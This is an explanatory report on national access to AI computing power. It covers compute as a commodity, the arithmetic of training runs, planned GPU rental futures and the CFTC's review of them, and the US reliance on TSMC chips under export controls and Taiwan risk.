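# Can a country get AI computing power without making chips?

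## What computing power is and what would make it a commodity

Computing power, or compute for short, is the capacity to do the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialized chips, and hardly any country can make the most advanced ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the chips of one American company, Nvidia, account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), but only a handful have set aside money for compute.

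Researchers disagree about whether a country without leading chip factories can simply buy compute, as it buys wheat or oil, partly because a country can make chips without having much compute, or have compute without making chips. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the locations where six large cloud companies rented out AI chips in October 2023. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, had one such location, and it offered only a chip model from 2017. Switzerland makes no leading AI chips but has since trained its own large language model on imported ones.

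Almost no country can be fully self-sufficient in AI. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and think any country would struggle to cover them all. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, likewise find that almost no country could feasibly own every layer. The dispute is therefore over how dangerous it is to depend on others.

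### From one operation to a trained model

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training builds the model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both consist essentially of multiplying and adding these numbers.

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, does many of these calculations at once. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, a chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, lists 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Otherwise, the rate is about 989 trillion.

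A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory is poor for inference, because the arithmetic has to wait for data to arrive from the memory beside the chip. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes, so it does not fit on one H100. Two H100s can hold it, but they take about 21 milliseconds to read through it once, and they must do so for every word fragment (token) they generate. The arithmetic for that token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators make up some of the lost time, but not all of it, by serving many users at once.

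Training also requires fast links between chips, because thousands of them have to work as a single machine. They split the work, exchange results and wait for the slowest chip before continuing. The links between neighboring H100s carry 900 gigabytes a second, and a separate network connects them to the rest of the data hall.

The Swiss model, Apertus, makes a good worked example. Two universities and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token of text, and the larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

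6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives a fuller count of 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. At a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second each, 4,096 chips would finish in 19 days. The real run, on Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, used about 6 million chip-hours, which is 61 days for 4,096 chips. Each chip therefore delivered a little under a third of its rated speed while it was working. Overheads bring the report's realistic estimate to 90 days.

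Some of that loss is normal anywhere. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of it to the system around the chips. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, has 10,752 of these chips, but its builders had designed it for many kinds of science. Early runs sped up and slowed down unpredictably because of interacting faults in the chip drivers, operating system, network and shared storage. The engineers had to move the 63 terabytes of training text onto faster disks. The need for compute also continues after release. The follow-up, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), used roughly 2 million more chip-hours, not counting evaluation and trial runs.

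### Four tests of a commodity

For a country that has to import it, a good is a commodity if its units are interchangeable, many independent sellers offer it, anyone can look up its price, and no government can block its supply.

Wheat is a commodity. A miller who orders a standard grade does not care which farm grew it, dozens of countries export it, and exchanges publish its price throughout the day. When a government bans exports, as India did in 2022, importers buy from other countries and pay more. The American F-35 fighter jet is not a commodity by any of these measures. Only Lockheed Martin makes it, governments negotiate its price, and an air force cannot switch to another type without retraining its pilots. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying Russian air-defense missiles, even though Turkish firms were making parts for the aircraft.

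Compute is partly a commodity, and how close it comes depends on the test. Units of compute measured in FLOP are not fully interchangeable, because, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, a chip or system that excels at one task may do much worse at another. Even chips sold under the same name can differ. Nvidia sells the H100 in two versions, and the plug-in card has about three quarters of the other's arithmetic speed and 60% of its memory speed. The US government's export-control measure, total processing performance, multiplies trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the operation, which gives an H100 about 15,800, but it leaves out memory and the links between chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that changing to another maker's chip can also mean rewriting software and retraining engineers.

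Location also makes computing power less interchangeable. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as hard to move, because its chips must sit close together with enormous power and cooling, and inference as somewhat easier. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, built a trade model of compute for 85 countries. Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the cost and sells at a world price, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Once Lokshin adds a premium for buyers' distrust of foreign jurisdictions, low-cost developing countries lose nearly all of their potential exports to rich ones. This is a calibrated model, not a record of actual trade, but it suggests that buyers will not treat computing power from Kyrgyzstan as equal to the same amount from Texas.

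Friedman argues in *Can Compute Commoditize if it's Not Fungible?* that none of this rules out a commodity market. Electricity and natural gas vary by place and hour, but both have deep markets because traders agreed on a reference product and price deviations from it. For Friedman, the more serious obstacle is that compute has no equivalent of the pipes, storage and delivery points that make gas prices converge.

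The number of sellers depends on where in the supply chain one counts. Many firms rent out chips, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nearly all sellers also rely on the same foundry in Taiwan, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

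Computing power mostly had no open price as of September 2025. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) described the market that month as "almost entirely bespoke", meaning that the client explains what it wants and the vendor names a price. Exchanges have been trying to change this with published rental prices and futures.

Compute looks most like the jet in that governments can deny access to it. They can withhold chips, chipmaking tools, design software or cloud access, and they can sanction a firm's customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip exports to most of the world. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) summarized the stated aim as keeping a large middle tier of countries at least a generation behind the best models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, so it is better evidence of what the United States can do than of its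 current policy.

### How much is enough

The 2025 rule set its limit in FLOP. It was meant to allow the middle tier training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the class of GPT-4, but not runs of 10²⁶. Thinking about access this way is useful in general, because "having compute" can mean at least three things.

The lowest degree of computing power is enough to run models. Two H100s can run a single copy of Apertus, though serving a whole population takes far more. The next degree is enough to train ordinary models, which Alps gave Switzerland. Training the best models takes much more. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 74 times the Apertus run. Alps would need nearly five years to do that much computation, even if every chip worked on nothing else at the speed each reached for Apertus. Training compute at the frontier has also grown about fivefold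 a year since 2020, so a country that buys one big machine and stops will fall behind.

Most countries are on the lower steps or below them. Oxford Internet Institute research, quoted by Deloitte, found that only 34 countries host any public AI compute and 24 have compute fit for training. Even a rich country may settle for less than the top step. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Isambard-AI, Britain's flagship public machine, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times that. It concludes that Britain is buying "inference sovereignty": the means to run models at home, along with national models and the capacity to evaluate others.

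### Five routes

A country that cannot make leading chips has five ways to gain access to them or manage without them. Most countries combine several.

- It can buy chips and install them at home. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, note that the equipment costs about the same worldwide, so a latecomer pays no great penalty on price. It still needs electricity, and sometimes an export licence.
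- It can rent chips that stay in someone else's data center. This is no poor relation of owning: some of the largest AI developers run mainly on rented compute, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. But the owner, or the owner's government, can cut the renter off.
- It can make weaker substitutes. China's Huawei is the main case, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.
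- It can need less, by finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations.
- It can use models that others have trained, either by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may copy, or by paying a company for access over the internet. The download cannot be taken back, though it needs chips to run on. Paid access needs no chips and lasts as long as the provider and its government allow.

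### Four positions

*The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure*, by the World Bank economists Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues (2026), gives the clearest statement of the view that trade is enough. It argues that cloud computing is becoming a standardized good, which countries will produce wherever energy, skills, regulation and risk make it cheapest. But its model assumes a uniform unit and a uniform technology, so it cannot be evidence that compute passes the first test. Tanner and colleagues defend a more cautious version, "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts foreign supply but maps its weak points and buys from several partners.

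Others argue that whoever controls chip manufacturing controls access to compute. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argues that governments can control compute much more easily than algorithms or know-how because it is physical and comes through a narrow supply chain. Egan wants the United States to use that control to keep frontier compute at home and among its closest allies, while supplying partners with "subfrontier" compute. Egan disagrees with the World Bank economists mainly on the fourth test. A buyer who wants only the lower degrees of access has less to fear from Egan's plan than one who wants the highest.

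A third camp expects more efficient methods to make chips less important. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early case for governing AI through its hardware, cites the researcher Rishi Bommasani on the possibility of unforeseen improvements that need little compute but drastically change what a system can do. Egan replies that repeating an advance has always cost less than making it first, and that whoever has the most compute also gains the most from each better method.

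Finally, some analysts think the ability to use AI matters more than the stock of chips. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, comes close to this view when it argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI rapidly "can outweigh" the pursuit of sovereignty over it. This is a claim about priorities. A hospital or tax office that adopts AI still needs someone's chips to run it.

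## GPU futures: the attempt to trade computing power like oil

On 12 May 2026, two American firms, CME Group and Silicon Data, announced a plan to let people trade the future rental price of Nvidia chips, much as they already trade the future price of oil. The aim was to give AI computing power an open price. CME Group runs several large US futures exchanges, and Silicon Data is a start-up that tracks chip rental prices. CME Group's chief executive, Terry Duffy (2026), called compute "the new oil of the 21st century".

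Nobody has traded GPU futures yet. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates futures markets, has delayed them twice, and trading will not start before early 2027. The agency's reasons matter beyond the futures market because most of them are grounds for doubting that an hour on a chip is a commodity.

### How the contracts would work

A future is a standard contract to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed today. The buyer gains and the seller loses if the price ends up higher than agreed, and the reverse happens if it ends up lower. Some oil futures end with the seller delivering barrels to the buyer. The compute contracts would settle in cash, which means the losing side would pay the other the difference in price and no one would hand over any computing time.

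To calculate the difference, both sides need a price they accept. CME would take it from a price index, a single figure that a publisher calculates from many deals or offers. Silicon Data publishes one index for Nvidia's H100 chip and another for the B200, which belongs to the generation after the H100. Silicon Data (2025) launched the H100 index with 3.5 million price points from various rental platforms. It adjusts these prices for differences between configurations.

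CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out the terms. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for a month. The price moves in steps of one cent per GPU-hour, or $7.30 per contract, and traders could fix a price for any of the next 36 months.

Suppose a company will need 100 H100s for a month next spring, at whatever the market rate is by then. It can protect itself with a hedge, a trade that offsets a risk it already has. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. If the company can buy 100 contracts at that price (a real futures price would probably differ somewhat from today's rental price), it has fixed the cost of 73,000 hours:

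| | Price rises to $3.60 | Price falls to $2.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for 73,000 hours | $262,800 | $175,200 |
| Gain or loss on the futures | +$47,450 | −$40,150 |
| Net cost | $215,350 | $215,350 |

CME's fees would add about $685 for a non-member customer. The company also needs spare cash, because futures exchanges collect losses daily, well before the rent is due. A chip owner who fears falling prices would sell contracts instead, and so might a bank that has accepted chips as loan collateral.

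Governments could use the same hedge. A country that wanted to rent as many chip-hours as went into Apertus, about 6 million, would need some 8,200 contracts to cover the rent, which would be $17.7 million at the November price. Without the hedge, a 22% price rise like the one in the first column would cost it another $3.9 million.

### What an H100 costs by the hour

A 22% rise is plausible. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100 rental index of Ornn, a rival of Silicon Data, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. Companies that could not get enough newer chips had gone back to the H100, which came out in 2022.

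Cloud companies raised their prices too. *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a news item from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, lists increases of 17% to 21% in the cloud company Nebius's rental prices for Nvidia chips from 1 October. Nebius also raised one of its charges for ordinary memory by about 41% during a memory-chip shortage.

Measures of GPU rental prices differ, which is a problem for futures. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures for mid-October. An index of completed rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, from a sample of only 36 listings, was $3.53.

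| Measure in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn index, 7 September | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | – | 정 |
| Nebius list price from 1 October | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $9.50 | 钛媒体 |
| Completed rentals, 16 October | $2.74 | – | – | – | EconoTimes |
| Median advertised price, 12–18 October | $3.53 | – | – | – | EconoTimes |
| Implied rental price, 28 November | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 | EconoTimes |

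The October index of completed rentals was 4.6% higher than 30 days earlier, so it was at about $2.62 in mid-September. Ornn's index was $3.28 nine days before that. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the rental price of an H100 fell by a fifth in little more than a week or the two indexes count different deals.

### Why one H100-hour is not the same as another

List prices for the same chip vary even more. In a comparison by IntuitionLabs, Microsoft charges $98.32 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, or $12.29 a chip. The specialist cloud company CoreWeave charges about $6.16 a chip and Lambda $3.99, while the median on Vast.ai, a marketplace for spare capacity, is $2.00. Keenable's *The cheapest H100s rent for $1.60–$1.79 an hour* (2026) reports a similar sixfold spread across 13 providers but notes that the cheap and expensive offers "are not equivalent products".

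Much of the difference is in the links between chips. These matter little to someone running a small model on a single H100, but nobody could train Apertus on 4,096 H100s scattered among Vast.ai's independent data centers, however low the price.

The length of the contract also matters. The cheapest hours are often interruptible, meaning the owner can take the chip back in the middle of a job. On-demand rental costs more, and a customer who commits for a year or longer usually gets a discount but has to keep paying if its plans change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate price series for terms from on-demand to five years. The research firm had to survey buyers and sellers to gather these prices, and it reports that clusters were hard to find during the shortage.

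Location can rule out a cheaper chip, as when a hospital must keep patient records in its own country and the chip is on another continent. Reliability also matters, because a well-maintained cluster loses less time to faults and does more work per paid hour. Software and support add to the price. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips itself, says the largest cloud companies include compliance, support and global infrastructure in their rates, and can charge more than twice as much for an H100 as a specialist does.

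Index publishers try to adjust for all this. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from large and specialist cloud providers, marketplaces and brokers, combined with surveys of longer contracts. This average is useful to a customer whose own price moves with it, even if nobody pays exactly that price.

The autumn of 2026 shows how a hedge can miss. A customer renting H100s on demand from Nebius saw the price rise by 65 cents on 1 October, from $3.85 to $4.50. Between mid-September and mid-October the index of completed rentals rose by about 12 cents. For 100 chips over a month, that customer's bill went up by $47,450, and a hedge on that index at its mid-September level would have paid back $8,760. (CME would use Silicon Data's index, which might have followed Nebius more closely.)

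Hedging is even harder for a customer whose chip has no planned futures contract. CME plans none for the H200, so someone renting H200s would probably have to hedge with H100 or B200 contracts. In the last week of November, the H200's rental price rose 14.7%, while the B200's rose 4.7% and the H100's rose 2.1%.

### The regulator's doubts

On 11 August, CME set 5 October as the launch date. Eight days later, the CFTC asked for public comments, which Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows* (2026) described as an early step toward rules for the market. The agency is open to the idea. *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) quotes its chairman, Michael Selig, promising to do for compute what American markets did for the commodities of the industrial age.

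Even so, the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) raises many doubts. Most spending on compute is under private agreements whose terms the parties seldom disclose, and a few large suppliers may be able to set prices. The CFTC's preliminary view is that compute may not yet be interchangeable, standardized or liquid enough for an ordinary futures market. The CFTC also asks whether contracts should settle on data that it may be unable to observe or verify.

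US law bars exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, and there are obvious ways someone might manipulate this one. A cloud company could change its posted rate, move capacity on or off a platform that feeds the index, or hold back deals while the publisher is collecting prices. A trader with 10,000 contracts would make $730,000 from a ten-cent rise in the index. If the index relies heavily on a small rental platform, overpaying to rent enough chips there to cause that rise could cost much less.

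Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, made essentially this argument to the CFTC. *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports his warning that indexes of on-demand and short-term rentals are likely to attract manipulators, because those markets are thin and it takes little money to move prices. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, adds that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand.

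Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, replies that Silicon Data's indexes are robust and use prices from many specialist cloud companies rather than depending on a few giants. This makes it harder for one giant to move the index. But it also makes the index a weaker measure of the giants' prices, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

Wilson has a stake in the answer, too. DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the contracts, and Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange, a marketplace that supplies the index with data. CME's venture arm has also invested in Silicon Data. None of this shows that anyone would rig the price, but the CFTC had asked about similar conflicts of interest, specifically whether those best placed to influence the price also supply the data behind it.

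Other companies object mainly to the delay. Duffy questioned the long review when Kalshi, a prediction-market company, already offered something similar, as Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*. Ornn thinks existing law is enough if the CFTC applies it flexibly, according to Lai (2026) in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Ornn, warned that trading could move offshore without an American market. Shanghai is one possible destination, since its government has listed compute futures among its financial ambitions.

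On 21 September the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, as 金融界 reported in *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, called the extra scrutiny normal for a new market. By late October the agency had more than 100 responses to read, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

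On 4 November CME agreed to the CFTC's request for another 60 days, until about 8 January 2027, on the condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. CME had good reason to ask for this, because American exchanges can often list a new contract simply by certifying that it follows the rules. As of early December, no later decision was known.

Its main rival is Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange. ICE announced futures on Ornn's index in May and on an index from the compute exchange NATIVX in July, but gave no launch date for its GPU contracts. The NATIVX index tracks compute and connectivity, with an adjustment for energy. A third company, Architect, plans its own exchange, also with Ornn. Chmiel (2026) notes in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* that the competing contracts use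 different benchmarks. If several launch, an H100-hour may have several prices before the market settles on one.

### How far the oil comparison goes

Traders can store oil when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, which evens out the price, and most rich importing countries hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Computing time can't be stored, so a chip-hour that no one uses is lost. That alone does not rule out futures, because electricity is also hard to store, and the CFTC cites it as a precedent. But it does mean sharper price swings, and it means that a country can stockpile only chips, not computing time.

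Chips, unlike oil, go out of date. An H100 from 2022 now competes with much faster successors, and its parts wear out. How quickly it loses value is in dispute. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming too long a life for their chips, but the rise in the H100's price last summer is evidence against a rapid decline. Still, the H100 rented for about half as much as a B200 on Ornn's index in September and for less than a third as much in the late-November figures. CME's longest contracts would set a price on the H100 seven years after its release, so traders would have to judge whether anyone will still want it by then.

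Oil also has far more producers than AI chips do. Dozens of countries pump it, and the largest producer, the United States, accounts for less than a quarter of the world's supply. Both of CME's contracts follow the rental price of Nvidia chips, so a decision by Nvidia, TSMC or the US government can affect every seller at once.

The history of who controlled oil is a better guide here than its price. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare today's "sovereign AI" deals with the concessions that gave American and British companies exclusive rights to Middle Eastern oil, which could leave a country without control of the oil under its own soil. They admit that the parallel is imperfect, since the oil companies came for a resource that the host country had, while AI companies come to sell one. This difference weakens the buyer's position in one way.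 Governments eventually nationalized their oil fields and kept pumping, but a government that seized a data center would get only the chips in it, with no claim on the next generation.

A futures contract does nothing about this, because it protects against changes in price, not loss of supply. Suppose the company with 100 contracts loses its access to H100s, perhaps because it is Chinese and new US rules limit what cloud companies may rent to it. It has no chips whether the price rises or falls. It collects $47,450 if the price has risen to $3.60, and owes $40,150 if the price has fallen to $2.40, perhaps because customers like it have had to leave the market.

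A payout from oil futures would usually help a country under an embargo. When Arab producers stopped selling to the Netherlands in 1973, oil companies rerouted cargoes from elsewhere, and the Dutch could buy them at the higher price. A country that cannot get Nvidia's chips has few other sellers to buy from, even with a payout from GPU futures.

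## The United States: leading in AI with chips made in Taiwan

The United States has the most AI computing power of any country, but it can't yet make a finished Nvidia chip at home. It hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch AI and Federal Reserve figures, puts China's share at 15% and the European Union's at less than 5%. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, so the American share would be about 13 million if the 75% holds for all of it. Factories in Taiwan made nearly all of those chips. The United States is therefore an importer too, but it has unusual power over its supplier.

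### One chip, from design to server

Nvidia designs the B300, one of its most expensive chips to rent, in California. The chip has 208 billion transistors, far too many to place by hand, so engineers use software to lay out the circuits and check them before manufacturing. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA sell most of this software.

TSMC then prints the design onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. Each machine costs about $200 million or more. It fires a laser at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and German-made mirrors direct the resulting light. ASML's light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego, which is one reason the US government has a say in where ASML can sell its machines.

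A wafer spends three months or more in the factory, or fab, while TSMC builds up the chip layer by layer. TSMC's rivals are much smaller. It had sales of $122.5 billion in 2025, compared with $12.6 billion for Samsung's foundry business, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). The gap has probably widened since. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion, about three quarters of the total for the ten largest foundries, based on TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

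Being first with a new process is not enough to win AI customers. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer chips on the market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but those were processors for laptops and phones. ("2-nanometer" names a generation and doesn't measure anything on the chip.) To switch foundries, Nvidia would have to redesign an AI chip for the new foundry's process and trust that foundry to make very large chips with few defects.

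The B300 also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which together hold 288 gigabytes. SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM mostly in South Korea. The third supplier, Micron, is American but has made most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

Packaging joins these parts. TSMC mounts the B300's two large pieces of silicon beside the memory on a base with much finer wiring than a circuit board's, a method it calls CoWoS. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) estimates that Nvidia holds about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes a small city where TSMC is turning sugarcane fields into one of the world's largest packaging sites.

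Finally, Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build the chips into servers. They do much of this in Taiwan and Mexico, and increasingly in Texas.

In the table, the software share is TrendForce's estimate for 2024, the memory shares are Counterpoint Research's for the third quarter of 2025, and the server share is a figure Taiwanese officials often give.

| Stage | Main companies | Where they do the work | Market share |
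|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Over 80% of AI accelerators (MUFG) |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Mostly United States | About 75% together |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, some in Arizona | 69.9% of all foundry sales in 2025 (Focus Taiwan), and almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI) |
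| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | 57%, 22% and 21% |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Nearly all of Nvidia's leading AI chips |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | About 90% for all Taiwanese companies |

### Why the United States still gets the chips

Taiwan could in principle refuse to sell its chips. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, but suspended them within two days. Restricting exports to the United States would be far more dangerous for Taiwan, because TSMC can't run its fabs without American companies. Of the six long-time tool suppliers TSMC named for its first Arizona plant, three were American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), two were Dutch and one was Japanese. Their machines need spare parts and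 regular servicing, so a fab that lost its suppliers would gradually stop working.

Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defense. A 1979 US law makes it American policy to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons, though it doesn't oblige American forces to fight. Any Taiwanese government is unlikely to risk that support over chip sales, particularly because Nvidia, Apple and other North American customers bring in about three quarters of TSMC's revenue.

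America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, more than five times TSMC's sales in 2025. They also order early. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a process, preparing the factories and reaching high-volume production takes more than five years. TSMC therefore plans its capacity with its customers and its "customers' customers", who are mainly cloud companies. A government that decides in 2026 to acquire a national supercomputer had no part in those plans. It can still buy Nvidia chips, but it is competing for output that TSMC planned around other buyers' forecasts.

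### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The United States can also decide who else gets TSMC's chips. Export controls usually cover goods leaving a country's own territory, but the US foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or with machines derived from them. Every advanced foundry uses such machines, so almost any advanced chip can fall under the rule. Whether the seller needs an export licence depends on what the chip can do, where it is going and who will use it.

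Suppose a Chinese internet company designs an AI chip that exceeds the US performance limits, and asks TSMC to make it. The designer, the factory and the buyer are all outside the United States, but TSMC would etch the chip with American machines. TSMC would therefore need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, and would probably not get one. If TSMC shipped the chips anyway, the US government could fine it or cut off its supply of tools.

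The rule dates from 1959, but it became important in the chip industry only in 2020, when the first Trump administration widened it to stop foundries from supplying Huawei. Huawei was then TSMC's second-largest customer, accounting for about 14% of its sales. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei that September. In 2022 the Biden administration extended the rule to advanced AI chips for China in general.

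This power has limits. Foundries have to know who their customers really are, and in 2024 analysts found TSMC-made silicon inside Huawei's AI chips, apparently ordered by another Chinese company. The rule also works only while foundries need American tools, which gives China a strong reason to develop its own. For now, the United States and Taiwan depend on each other, but the United States has written its leverage into law, and Taiwan has no comparable control over what American companies do with their chips.

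### What a blockade would cost

None of this protects the supply if ships and aircraft can't leave Taiwan. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade could stop chip production without any damage to the fabs, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. Gas generates close to half of its electricity, and the legal minimum for gas reserves has been about 11 days' supply.

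Estimates of the damage are very large and very rough. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output. Taiwan would lose 40% of its output, China 16.7% and the United States 6.7%. Bloomberg put the cost of a blockade without a war at 5% of world output, with the United States losing 3.3%. The research firm Rhodium Group made a narrower estimate in 2022, that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or a military response. Up to $1.6 trillion of that was revenue companies would lose without Taiwanese chips. These figures include cars, phones and other products with chips, so they don't measure the damage to AI separately.

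For AI, the main loss would be growth, since existing data centers would keep running. The world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI. If the supply of new chips stopped for a year, the world would end that year with about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had. This assumes the trend would have continued and ignores chips already in warehouses. The United States would keep its lead over most countries, because those countries buy from the same fabs. China would lose less of its growth than others because it makes some AI chips itself, though Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

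### How much Arizona can replace

TSMC is building a group of plants in Phoenix, Arizona, in response to this risk and to pressure from Washington. The planned investment has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that President Trump said $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December, and that TSMC corrected the figure. According to the City of Phoenix, the share of usable chips at the first fab is on par with that at TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so the earlier doubt about whether Americans could run such a factory has mostly gone.

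However, most of the site is still planned or under construction. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for installing machines, and *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports the schedule that TSMC gave investors in October.

| Arizona plant | Process | State of work in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | High-volume production since late 2024 | GeekRadar |
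| Second fab | 3 nm | Installing machines, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 | 张 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Machines due in September 2027, volume production by 2030 | Chen, GeekRadar |
| Fourth fab | – | Site preparation under way in July | Chen |
| Fifth fab | – | Construction began on 4 December, no production date | GeekRadar |
| First packaging plant | – | Early construction | GeekRadar |

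In 2026 TSMC makes only 4-nanometer chips in Arizona. It makes its newer 3- and 2-nanometer chips, which brought in 33% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter, elsewhere. Nvidia's B300 AI chip uses a 4-nanometer process, but its successor, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometer process, which TSMC won't have running in volume in Arizona until well into 2027. Nvidia must also share the first Arizona fab with other customers, including Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from it this year.

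Even the AI chips made in Arizona have to cross the Pacific twice. In July 2026, TSMC's Arizona fab produced some of its first silicon for the GB300, which combines B300s with an Nvidia central processor. TSMC then had to send it to Taiwan for packaging, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). Finished chips can then go to Texas, where Foxconn has built a plant for GB300 servers in Houston and Wistron has an assembly line in Dallas. A blockade of Taiwan would leave Arizona with silicon that nobody nearby could package at scale. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant near Phoenix that may help, but it doesn't expect to start production until 2028.

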